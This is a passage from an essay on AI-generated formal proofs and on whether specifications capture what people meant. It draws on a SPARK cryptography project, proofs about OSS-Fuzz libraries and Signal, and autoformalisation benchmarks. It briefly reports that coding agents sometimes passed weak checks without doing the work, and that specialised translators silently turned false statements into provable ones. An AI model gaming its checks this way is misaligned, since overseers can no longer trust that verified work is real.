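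GNATprove eventually proved all 49,280 obligations for about 77,700 lines of code. Roughly a tenth of the obligations were for a data structure that a person had written. Partway through, the project switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and Philipp saw no change in quality. This fits the idea that the checker matters more than the generator, although both generators were strong models.

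Three of the components together took about 16 hours of human time and €150 in model fees. One was FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. It took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable version. The ratio is 40 to 1, or about 20 to 1 after counting review and the time spent preparing instructions for the agents. Philipp treats the figure as illustrative because it rests on a single comparison.

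The project abandoned only one attempt, a brief experiment in which the agent tried to prove that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. A proof checker could have verified a finished proof, but no check could measure progress towards one, so the loop had no useful feedback to give the agent.

### Two defects that passed every proof

The number of obligations is a poor measure of how much was proved. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and a key-exchange function called X25519, GNATprove proved that the code computes the right result according to a mathematical model. For all the quantum-resistant methods and network protocols, it proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside a list, which does not rule out wrong results.

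The FrodoKEM code contained a defect of this kind. One routine packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers, and the agent wrote it to always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. GNATprove still proved every obligation, because packing the wrong number of bits causes no run-time error. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest version. The tests for the larger versions, which compare the output with published answers byte for byte, exposed the mistake.

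The SSH defect was harder to notice. After two computers agree on a shared secret, they derive several encryption keys from it by feeding four items into a hash function. The standard requires

key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

but the agent wrote

key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

Here K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, X is a letter that distinguishes the keys, and ‖ joins the items. All the obligations held, and the opening exchange succeeded, because it depends only on H. But when the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense.

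Running two copies of the agent's program against each other would not have revealed the mistake, because both would have derived the same wrong keys and could still have communicated. Similarly, if the compressor and decompressor implemented the file format with the same error, the round-trip theorem would still be true, but the program could not open files made by other software.

In both cases the proof was valid, but nobody had specified the missing property. The agents had written the contracts from their own reading of the standards, so the prover could check the code only against that reading. Where a check was weak, the agents sometimes passed it without doing the work. Philipp concludes that an agent can be trusted only as far as its feedback is strong, and that the project's reliability came from combining proofs with published test answers, independent programs and human review.

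This kind of proof cannot cover some properties. For example, a correct cryptographic program can leak a secret through the time it takes to run, so the project used tools to measure timing and required several components to pass those tests. The proofs also apply only to the SPARK source code, and the compiler that turned it into machine code was not proved correct.

Philipp suggests that independent agents could derive programs and tests from the same standard, so that one wrong assumption is less likely to affect both. This would help only to the extent that the agents misread the standard in different ways, and language models often make the same errors.

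### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, applied AI-written proofs to software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project took its specifications from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source libraries. For each part of a library to be tested, a programmer has written a short program, called a harness, that passes arbitrary bytes to the library. A crash counts as a bug, as does the failure of an assertion (a condition the programmer expected always to hold). Fuzzing tries as many inputs as time allows. Anthropic and Theorem turned the same harnesses into theorems about every input up to a size limit.

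According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 harnesses. Each theorem states that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks.

This arrangement avoids one weakness of the SPARK project, since people had written the harnesses for another purpose before any model tried to prove anything about them. In this method, which *Pre-QED* (2026) calls OSS-Verify, the harness defines correct behaviour and nobody writes a separate specification. With a harness that only looks for crashes, the theorem establishes only that the code doesn't crash. If the harness also compresses data, decompresses the result and compares it with the original, the theorem establishes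 that decompression recovers the original data as well.

The proofs are about machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted, but they are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The proof for that one program is about three times as long as the whole seL4 proof. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, and a person would probably have found shorter proofs, but length matters less when nobody has to read them.

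The attempt to prove the libraries correct uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote repairs for the bugs it found. Where a proof needed such a repair, the theorem applies to the repaired program, so anyone running the old version still has the bug. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of those Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check them.

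### The machine in the theorem

The theorems assume that each program runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux, in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and with all its libraries built in. RISC-V has a comparatively simple instruction set, which makes it easier to describe mathematically. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem as acknowledging that most people instead run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard library, glibc.

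The difference is large even for simple tasks. The routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the standard library that Anthropic and Theorem used. The glibc version for a recent x86 processor has 316, including 45 jumps. An ordinary program also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code begins with glibc as it does with the other library.

Leip's companies, Zellic and V12, started a project in mid-September 2026 to write such proofs for x86, and by the end of October they had a theorem about every run of one complete program. The theorem assumes, among other things, the exact processor of their test machine and a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. The result is early, but it suggests that the restriction to RISC-V could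 be removed with more work.

*Pre-QED* raises a different objection, that fuzz harnesses may be a poor basis for verification. A harness calls only some of a library's functions, in an order its author chose, while a real application may call others in a different order. The theorem does not cover those calls. Code can also produce wrong output without crashing.

The decompressor has a no-crash theorem, which covers damaged and malicious files but not whether the output is right, and a round-trip theorem, which covers the output but only for files that the library itself compressed. A newer version of the round-trip theorem, in the slides of a June talk from Lean (2026), replaces the fixed limit of about a gigabyte with any output limit that the caller chooses. Both theorems could hold even if the library used a private file format that no other program could read. A proof that the code follows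 RFC 1950, the published description of the format, would address that gap. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved this for a different implementation, the zlib code in the Linux kernel.

### Proofs about Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof about Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three parts. One agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. A mathematical model describes what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the specification people approved.

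The theorems cover forward secrecy, post-compromise security, authentication, and the secrecy of the opening handshake. Forward secrecy means that a thief who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes private again after a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys. Authentication prevents an outsider from posing as one of the participants.

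Cryptographers prove such properties in two ways, and the project used both. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and shows that no sequence of messages gives the attacker that key. A computational proof allows the attacker to run any efficient program, and shows that the attack will almost certainly fail if certain mathematical problems are hard. The computational proofs about Signal cover attackers with ordinary computers. The proof that the handshake stays secret against a future quantum computer is symbolic, so it does not cover weaknesses in the encryption itself.

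The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. (*Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the announcement published the same day, gives a lower figure of over three million lines.) The 250-to-1 ratio is a good reason to use a checker, but 26,000 lines would still fill a book of about 500 pages. If those lines omit an important condition, the guarantee may be weaker than users believe, even if all the proofs are valid.

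EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the main limits of the proofs. They cover a small program built on Signal's code library, not the whole library or the app. They apply to conversations between two people and exclude key generation, even though predictable keys would defeat the rest of the protection. The work took four weeks, and the agents marked about 1% of the code for closer human review.

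The researchers also tested whether their specifications were strong enough to rule out real bugs. They put two old bugs back into copies of the program, and the system proved that each copy violated one of the security theorems. An empty or careless specification would have failed this test. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were of known kinds.

### Code that people wrote

In the results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people had written the programs and the models supplied the proofs. The zlib conversion and most of the SPARK project are closer to the full pattern, in which the model writes both the program and the proof. Proving an existing program is harder in one respect, because the model cannot switch to a design that is easier to verify. If a proof fails, the model can only try another proof or repair the program. But a library that has been used for years has, unlike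 a newly generated program, passed many tests that no theorem covers.

In some of these projects, people also did more than the phrase "AI-written proof" suggests. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports the verification of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on RISC-V. Claude Code wrote the proofs, but the researchers devised the overall method and helped design many of the intermediate statements. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The researchers did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them.

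The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it. It also found a bug in the mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and another in the tool that exports this model to Lean. Both would be part of the trusted base of any Lean proof that used them. Attempting a proof can therefore expose mistakes in the trusted base, but only those that block the proof. If a mistake in the model makes an unsafe program look safe, the proof can succeed and the mistake can go unnoticed.

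### How often models succeed

Benchmarks measure how often a model finds a program and proof within a limited number of tries. Philipp cites Marmaragan, a tool from early 2025 that added annotations to existing Ada programs and completed the proofs for 50.7% of its test problems. Later that year Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a much larger benchmark for what they call vericoding, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages.

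| Language | Share solved by general-purpose models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Part of the difference arises because Dafny's automatic solvers fill in most proof steps, whereas a model working in Lean usually has to supply more of them itself. The problems also differed among the three languages. On the easier task of completing the proofs of finished Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

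These figures are old for this field. By the middle of 2026, Philipp's agents had completed every module they attempted, and the theorems about 123 libraries and Signal followed in the autumn. These are finished projects with targets that people selected, so they aren't comparable to benchmark scores, but they are far larger than anything in the 2025 benchmarks.

The 27% score for Lean is also less alarming than the same score would be for the runway detector, because when a model fails on a vericoding problem, the user gets no code and knows that the model failed.

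### A very accurate verifier instead of a sound one

Proof checkers need a formal specification and a mathematical model of the language or processor, and most software has neither. Neuro-formal verification, proposed in August 2026, would rely on a verifier that is highly accurate but not guaranteed to be sound. Such a verifier might handle large programs in any language, including programs for which a full proof would take too much work.

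How much this gives up depends on the generator. Suppose a share p of the drafts is right, the verifier accepts every right draft, and it also accepts each wrong draft with probability ε. Among accepted programs, the share that is wrong is

Pr[wrong | accepted] = (1 − p)ε / ((1 − p)ε + p)

| Share of drafts that are right | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% | Sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
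| 10% | 8% | 0.09% | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 0 |

If only one draft in a hundred is right, a verifier that rejects 99% of wrong drafts still leaves about half of the accepted programs wrong. The generator's error rate therefore affects the accepted programs, whereas with a sound checker it would only increase the number of drafts needed. The effect is greatest on hard problems, where most drafts are wrong.

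The table's figures apply only if the wrong drafts are typical. As with any learned judge, ε rises if developers train the model on the verifier's approval or let it revise a draft until the verifier accepts it.

Still, the zeros in the last column slightly understate the risk because they leave out the trusted base. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that a specification omits something important, a sound verifier cannot bring the total risk below about 1%. A verifier that adds another 0.01% of risk would then be nearly as good, and perhaps better if it can also spot such omissions. It may be a sensible choice for what Meyer calls Business software. A very accurate verifier could also screen drafts before a demanding attempt at proof, where its mistakes would only waste time.

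For critical software, the builders would have to establish ε by testing. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 wrong programs, all of which the verifier must reject. These programs must contain the kinds of mistakes the generator will make, and each new generator may make different ones. With a sound checker, the builders can replace the model without running such a test.

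## Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof checker can check that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what people wanted. This is why no proof revealed the SSH and FrodoKEM defects. The theorem about the AI-written zlib is short enough to show in full how a specification can differ from what was meant.

### Two functions that do nothing

In ordinary notation, the theorem that de Moura published states that

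decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes. The "ok" marks a result that is not an error. Now take these two functions:

compress(data, level) = data

decompress(file) = ok(file)

The first returns the data unchanged, and the second returns the file unchanged. Together they give ok(data), as the theorem requires, and the proof takes one line. But they save no space, and they cannot open files that other programs have compressed.

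The real library does compress, and it follows the published format, but somebody who read only the theorem could not know this.

De Moura explains the size limit as a by-product of the proof. The limit bounds the "fuel", a counter that guarantees that a loop eventually stops. In the newer version from Lean, callers can set their own limit, for instance to guard against "zip bombs", small files that expand until they fill a computer's memory. But that theorem covers only data that fit within the limit, so a decompressor that ignored the limit would also satisfy the theorem.

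The table lists some other things a user may want and one way to state each. Here "f encodes d" means that file f represents data d under the published standard.

| What the user wants | How to state it |
|---|---|
| It opens files from other programs | If f encodes d, then decompress(f) = ok(d) |
| Other programs can open its files | compress(d, level) encodes d, for every d and level |
| It rejects invalid files | If f encodes nothing, then decompress(f) is an error |
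| It respects the limit | If f encodes more data than the limit allows, then decompress(f, limit) is an error |
| It finishes promptly | The number of steps is at most a constant times the length of input and output together |
| It never makes a file much larger | compress(d, level) is at most 1% longer than d, plus a few bytes |

The do-nothing functions fail the first four conditions and meet the last two. The table leaves out the most obvious goal, making files smaller, because no lossless compressor can do that for every file. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. A compressor that shortened every n-bit file would have to turn two of them into the same file, and no decompressor could restore both. Users want the files they have to get smaller, and how much smaller depends on the distribution of those files, so engineers have to measure it.

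The condition about invalid files matters for security. In *Why verify zlib?*, Cuoq (2013) recalls a buffer overflow that Tavis Ormandy found in the original zlib in 2005. An attacker could trigger it with a malformed file, which the round-trip theorem does not cover. The AI-written library had a similar gap. Its ZIP archive reader had no theorems at all, and a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes made it crash. The 105 million fuzzing runs described on kirancodes.me found no memory error in the library's own code.

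Most of the table also depends on a mathematical version of the standard, which somebody has to write. According to Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*, the standard for DEFLATE, the format underlying zlib, is better than most but leaves some cases open. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal specification of DEFLATE, pointed out that nobody can verify the specification itself, and therefore tested it on a standard collection of files.

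Adding theorems doesn't always close the gap. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for a newer format, Zstandard. It relies on a table in which each entry gives a symbol to output and a range of possible next entries. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of the table:

- It has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of entries for its frequency.
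- No entry leads outside the table.
- For each symbol, exactly one of its entries leads to any given next entry.

An optimised decompressor needs all four. But if two symbols are equally frequent, swapping them throughout the table would leave all four true and make the program's output wrong. Testing against the sample tables in the published standard would probably expose the swap, so the ordinary tests are still useful.

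### A model that does not match the code

The AI-written zlib is a Lean program, so the theorem is about the code itself. For programs in other languages, engineers often prove theorems about a formal model, a mathematical description of what the program does. If an AI writes this description by reading the code, the description may not match the code.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark asks an AI to write formal models of eleven real systems in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. It checks whether each formal model is grammatical, runs, matches the code, and has the required safety properties. To compare a formal model with the code, the benchmark records the real system running and splits the record into steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A faithful formal model must allow every step.

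SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article by the benchmark's team, reports that newer language models scored close to 100% on grammar but averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on the safety properties. When the team asked for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, Claude essentially reproduced the appendix of the research paper that Etcd's method is based on. The result was grammatical and ran without errors, but it had little to do with Etcd's code.

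ZooKeeper, another system in the benchmark, lets a group of servers elect a leader. Each server stores one vote from each of the others, and a new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet's formal model kept both votes. Suppose there are five servers. Servers 1 and 2 support candidate A, servers 3 and 5 support B, and server 4 switches from A to B. The formal model can then count three votes for each candidate, while the real code would count three for B and two for A. Engineers who relied on this formal model might spend days investigating a bug that the real code doesn't have.

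The same formal model also left out behavior of the real system. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it moves its own round counter forward and then processes the message. Claude's version could not accept such a message, so it never entered states that real servers reach in every election. Such omissions are more dangerous than false alarms, because engineers could prove that nothing goes wrong in the formal model while the real system fails in one of the missing states.

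The team has since built an agent, Specula, that gets full marks for conformance and safety properties on the current tasks, so this weakness may not last. But those marks cover only the steps the team recorded. In one test, the recording contained no example of a certain lock operation, so the comparison gave no evidence about it.

### A theorem that is true but empty

A theorem with impossible assumptions is true but guarantees nothing. This happened with SP1's SLTI instruction. AI systems can also produce such empty theorems when they translate ordinary language into formal statements, a task called autoformalisation.

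An example in *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right number is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A specialised system called Kimina translated the statement into Lean and declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the Lean version could be proved even though the original statement is false. When given the version with 45, Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number.

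For the full test, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked, and had a language model alter each one to make it false. They gave both versions to eight translation systems and had a prover try to prove or refute every translation. If a false step becomes a provable statement, the system has changed its meaning, which they call silent correction. All four specialised systems did this often. Goedel, which translated correct steps best, also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it less.

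Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialised systems learned to repair mistakes because their training favoured statements with proofs. Repairing mistakes helps someone who wants a theorem but harms someone looking for errors. Their test also misses some unfaithful systems. One that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

Similar corrections occur with mistakes that people make naturally. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One cause was that Lean rejects statements with certain mistakes, such as multiplying two matrices of incompatible sizes, so the system kept revising the statement until the mistake was gone.

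### A precise statement of something else

A statement can also be grammatical and meaningful but differ from what people meant. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. One was that if a non-empty set of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The textbook means invertible matrices, but Lean's mathematical library, for convenience, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The formal version is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix is closed under products and inverses but does not contain the identity.

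An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced statements that Lean accepted as well formed in 87.2% of cases, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 statements that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Lean's error messages partly explain the gap. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 access to these messages and no other tools, the number of well-formed statements rose from 54 to 203. Of these, the number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127, and the number judged unfaithful rose from 9 to 76.

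Newer models do much better. Lean accepted about 95% of the statements from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the judge accepted 83% as faithful. A second AI review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 statements the judge had rejected. Nobody reviewed the statements the judge had accepted, so the true error rate is unknown.

For software, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, had language models write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. To explain the possible faults, they use a version of binary search that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. Each of these specifications is precise and wrong:

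| Faulty specification | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The list must be strictly increasing | It excludes valid lists such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| The list can be in any order | A correct binary search fails the proof, because it needs a sorted list |
| The answer must be a position in the list | A program that correctly returns −1 fails the proof |
| Any position of the number will do | A program that returns the last 20 passes |

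The earlier proof of binary search used the last of these specifications, which was right in that case because the program was allowed to return any match. The same condition can be wrong for another user.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models did so for 58% and 51%, and three open-weight models for between 21% and 26%. Writing a correct specification was sometimes harder than writing a correct program. Agarwal and colleagues could compare specification writing with ordinary programming on 187 of the problems where GPT-5.3 Codex got the specification wrong, and the model wrote a correct program for 153 of them.

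A model can also copy a bug from the code into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that language models wrote for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that was well formed and matched the original requirement. When a verifier wrongly accepted a program, it was usually because the faulty code had led the model to write a wrong specification, not one that was merely too weak.

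### How to check a specification

A translation program with fixed rules can replace the AI's reading of the code when the risk is that the formal model does not match it. Aeneas, for example, translates Rust programs into Lean. In *Why Lean?*, de Moura (April 2026) presented it as the route for a planned verification of Signal. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that engineers can fix a bug in a translation rule once for all programs, but have to correct an AI's mistakes one at a time. Where no such translator exists, they suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, but their point about fixed rules does not depend on that.

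Engineers can also test a specification before anyone tries to prove that a program meets it. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether specifications accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. They used Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Its specifications are logical statements that a computer cannot normally run, so the researchers extended a feature that turns them into executable checks. Many of the tests came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs. For GPT-5.3 Codex, 77% of specifications passed when the tests included only valid inputs and correct outputs, and 58% passed when the tests also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. *VerusEval* (2026) adds the useful rule that a specification earns no credit for rejecting a wrong output if it does so by excluding a valid input.

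Simple tests of this kind would catch several of the faults described above. If the do-nothing functions satisfy the specification of a compressor, the specification is too weak. Engineers can check whether a theorem is empty by looking for one concrete input that meets all its assumptions. This check would have exposed the faulty SLTI theorem.

De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, and proving that the fast program always gives the same output. For the coin machine, the slow program could try every combination of coins. People can run such a specification and check whether its answers are what they want, which is harder with a specification written in logical formulas.

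Somebody still has to read the result, because an AI reviewer alone is not enough. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes agents that translate a formal theorem back into ordinary language and compare it with the original text, while people review the main statements. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it passed 49 of 191 that had already failed a test. A reviewer can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose it rejects 10% of good specifications and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of all specifications are bad, about 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are bad, about 8% are. People who see that most alarms are false may stop reading them carefully.

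Reviewers should work from the requirement rather than the code, since faulty code misled the models that wrote specifications from it. Even then, reviewers may misunderstand the requirement in the same way the programmer did. Testing and review can reveal that a specification is wrong, but no proof can show that it matches an intention that nobody has fully written down.

### Why an obstacle is hard to define

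For the runway detector, the difficulty begins with writing the specification. A first attempt might be

for every scene s: if obstacle(s), then N(camera(s)) = "obstacle"

where N is the network and camera(s) is the image that the camera produces of scene s. To prove this, engineers would need mathematical definitions of three things: the possible scenes, the camera, and an obstacle.

None of the definitions is easy. The scenes would have to include every animal, vehicle and piece of debris in any light and weather. The camera's image depends on rain on the lens, glare and dirt. A concrete block counts as an obstacle and a shadow does not, but people disagree about cases such as a plastic bag or a bird that is about to fly away. Engineers could set a rule, such as counting any solid object more than 30 centimetres high. That definition would be precise, but it would leave out a sharp piece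 of metal that could burst a tyre.

Even if they succeeded, the specification might be impossible to meet, because of cases like the deer hidden behind a rise. The engineers could restrict the rule to visible obstacles, but then they would have to define "visible" without referring to what a person or network can recognise. They might require that the obstacle cover at least 50 pixels, but a grey animal in fog can cover 50 pixels and still be indistinguishable from the background.

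### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to extend proofs to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model includes probabilities, the proof can give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

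A very simple world model for a taxiing aircraft needs only its speed v, the reaction time t of its control system, and the deceleration a that its brakes provide. The stopping distance is

d = v · t + v²/(2a)

At 10 metres a second, with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is 35 metres. If the detector reports every stationary obstacle while it is more than 35 metres away, the aircraft will stop in time, and a proof checker could confirm the calculation. But on a wet surface the deceleration might be half as large, which would raise the stopping distance to 60 metres. The proof also assumes that the detector works, so if the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, the proof does not apply to that obstacle.

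Critics object that nobody has adequate world models for the dangers that matter most. Like Fetzer, they point out that a proof cannot guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to look for faults in the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their results did not cover the landing, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian atmosphere. Despite enormous investment in self-driving cars, none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

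Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless is harder still, because researchers would need to model its effects on the human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complex. Even with perfect equations, researchers would need detailed measurements of the particular body as a starting point.

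Supporters reply that the critics have picked an unnecessarily hard target, predicting what a virus does to a patient. A proof could instead show that a DNA synthesiser never produces any sequence on a list of known pathogens, that a machine cannot be operated without the right password, or that a chip stops working outside a permitted area. These statements are mostly about devices that people designed, which engineers can describe much more exactly than a living body.

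The reply is good, but the narrower guarantees also protect against less. A synthesiser that checks a list will still make a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. Its builders could make it refuse anything that resembles a pathogen, but it would then refuse some legitimate research too. Similarly, an aircraft that always assumes wet brakes will be safer but will have to taxi more slowly or detect obstacles from farther away. A cautious world model can be wrong in many details and still support a valid safety claim, as long as all its errors overestimate the danger, which has to be established by measurement.

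Since 2024, AI has greatly reduced the work of producing proofs, as the results for Signal and the open-source libraries show. That removes one obstacle to the proposal. But those proofs concern programs and processors, for which people had already written exact rules. The builders of the taxiing aircraft still have to find out how well the brakes hold on a wet runway and how often the detector misses a deer, which was always more work than proving the stopping distance.

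## Running a learned component behind guards and fallbacks

Builders who cannot prove that a learned component is right can still design the rest of the system so that the component's errors do little harm. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, advises treating every learned model as unreliable. One of its examples, from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets high prevents the burst even if the walls are thin.

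Guards and fallbacks work best when the system can check every output, and replace it if necessary, before anyone relies on it, because an error then only causes a delay.

### Wrong guesses that cost only time

Programs constantly choose between two paths, as binary search does when it compares the middle item with the key. A modern processor works on many instructions at once, so it often reaches such a choice before the comparison has finished. It then predicts the path and starts work on it. A simple predictor keeps a counter from 0 to 3 for each choice. It predicts "yes" if the counter is at 2 or 3, then raises the counter if the answer was yes and lowers it if the answer was no. Some processors use a perceptron, a very small neural network that learns while the program runs.

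The processor treats the work on the predicted path as provisional. If the prediction was wrong, it discards that work and takes the other path, so the program's results are the same either way. If each wrong prediction wastes 20 clock cycles, a predictor that is right 95% of the time wastes an average of one cycle per prediction. At 99%, the average is 0.2 cycles.

Discarding the results does not remove every trace of the work. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that use these traces to steal data. One version works like this:

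1. The attacker repeatedly runs code that checks whether a position is inside a list before reading it. The positions are all valid, so the predictor comes to expect "inside".
2. The attacker then gives a position outside the list, where a secret is stored. The processor predicts "inside", reads the secret, and uses it to choose which part of a second list to load.
3. The processor discovers the wrong prediction and discards the secret, but the loaded part of the second list stays in the cache, a small, fast memory.
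4. The attacker measures how long each part of the second list takes to read. The fastest part reveals the secret.

The processor's specification covered the program's results but not its timing, so the processor could meet the specification and still leak the secret.

Programs can use learned predictions in the same way. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) describes a search of a sorted list that starts where a learned function predicts the key will be. If the item there is too small, the program looks 2, then 4, then 8 places to the right, and so on, until it passes the key. It then runs an ordinary binary search on that range. In a list of a billion items, binary search alone checks about 30 items. Starting from a prediction, the program checks about 13 if the prediction is 100 places off, and about 58 if it is half a billion places off. A useless predictor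 therefore roughly doubles the search time, but the answer is still right. Unlike the learned database index, this method doesn't need a proven limit on how far off a prediction can be.

A file compressor that has not been proved correct can have a similar safeguard. After compressing a file, the program immediately decompresses the result and compares it with the original. If they differ, it stores the file uncompressed. This takes extra time, but the program never deletes an original that it cannot restore. The check does not protect against malicious files from elsewhere.

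When a wrong prediction costs money, a program can limit the loss by relying on the prediction less. Suppose skis cost $1 a day to rent and $100 to buy. A skier who rents for 100 days and then buys never pays more than twice the lowest possible amount. A skier who trusts a forecast of a short season and keeps renting could overpay by any amount if the forecast is wrong. In a compromise given by Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, the skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is for more than 100 days of skiing, and on day 200 otherwise. The skier pays at most 1.5 times the lowest amount if the forecast is right, and at most three times if it is wrong.

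### A learned filter with a backup

A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set, such as the addresses of a million dangerous websites. It has a row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions, each of which turns an address into a position in the row. To add an address, the program sets the bits at all its positions to 1. To look up an address, the program checks the bits at that address's positions. If any is 0, the address is certainly not in the set. If all are 1, the filter reports a dangerous site, although other addresses may have set those bits.

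The filter can therefore raise false alarms, but it never misses a dangerous site. With 10 bits per address and seven hash functions, the false-alarm rate is about (1 − e^(−0.7))⁷, or 0.8%.

A learned Bloom filter can do the same job with less memory:

1. The builder trains a function that scores addresses from 0 to 1, with high scores for dangerous ones, and chooses a threshold.
2. The builder runs the function on every address in the set and collects those that score below the threshold.
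3. The builder stores these missed addresses in an ordinary Bloom filter, the backup.
4. To look up an address, the program first computes its score. If the score reaches the threshold, the program reports a dangerous site. Otherwise it uses the backup filter's answer.

Every dangerous address either has a score that reaches the threshold or is in the backup, so the program misses none, however bad the learned function is. If the function recognises half of the dangerous addresses, the backup needs 5 million bits instead of 10 million, so the design saves memory as long as the function takes up less than 5 million bits.

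False alarms have no such guarantee. Their rate is

false-alarm rate = P + (1 − P) · B

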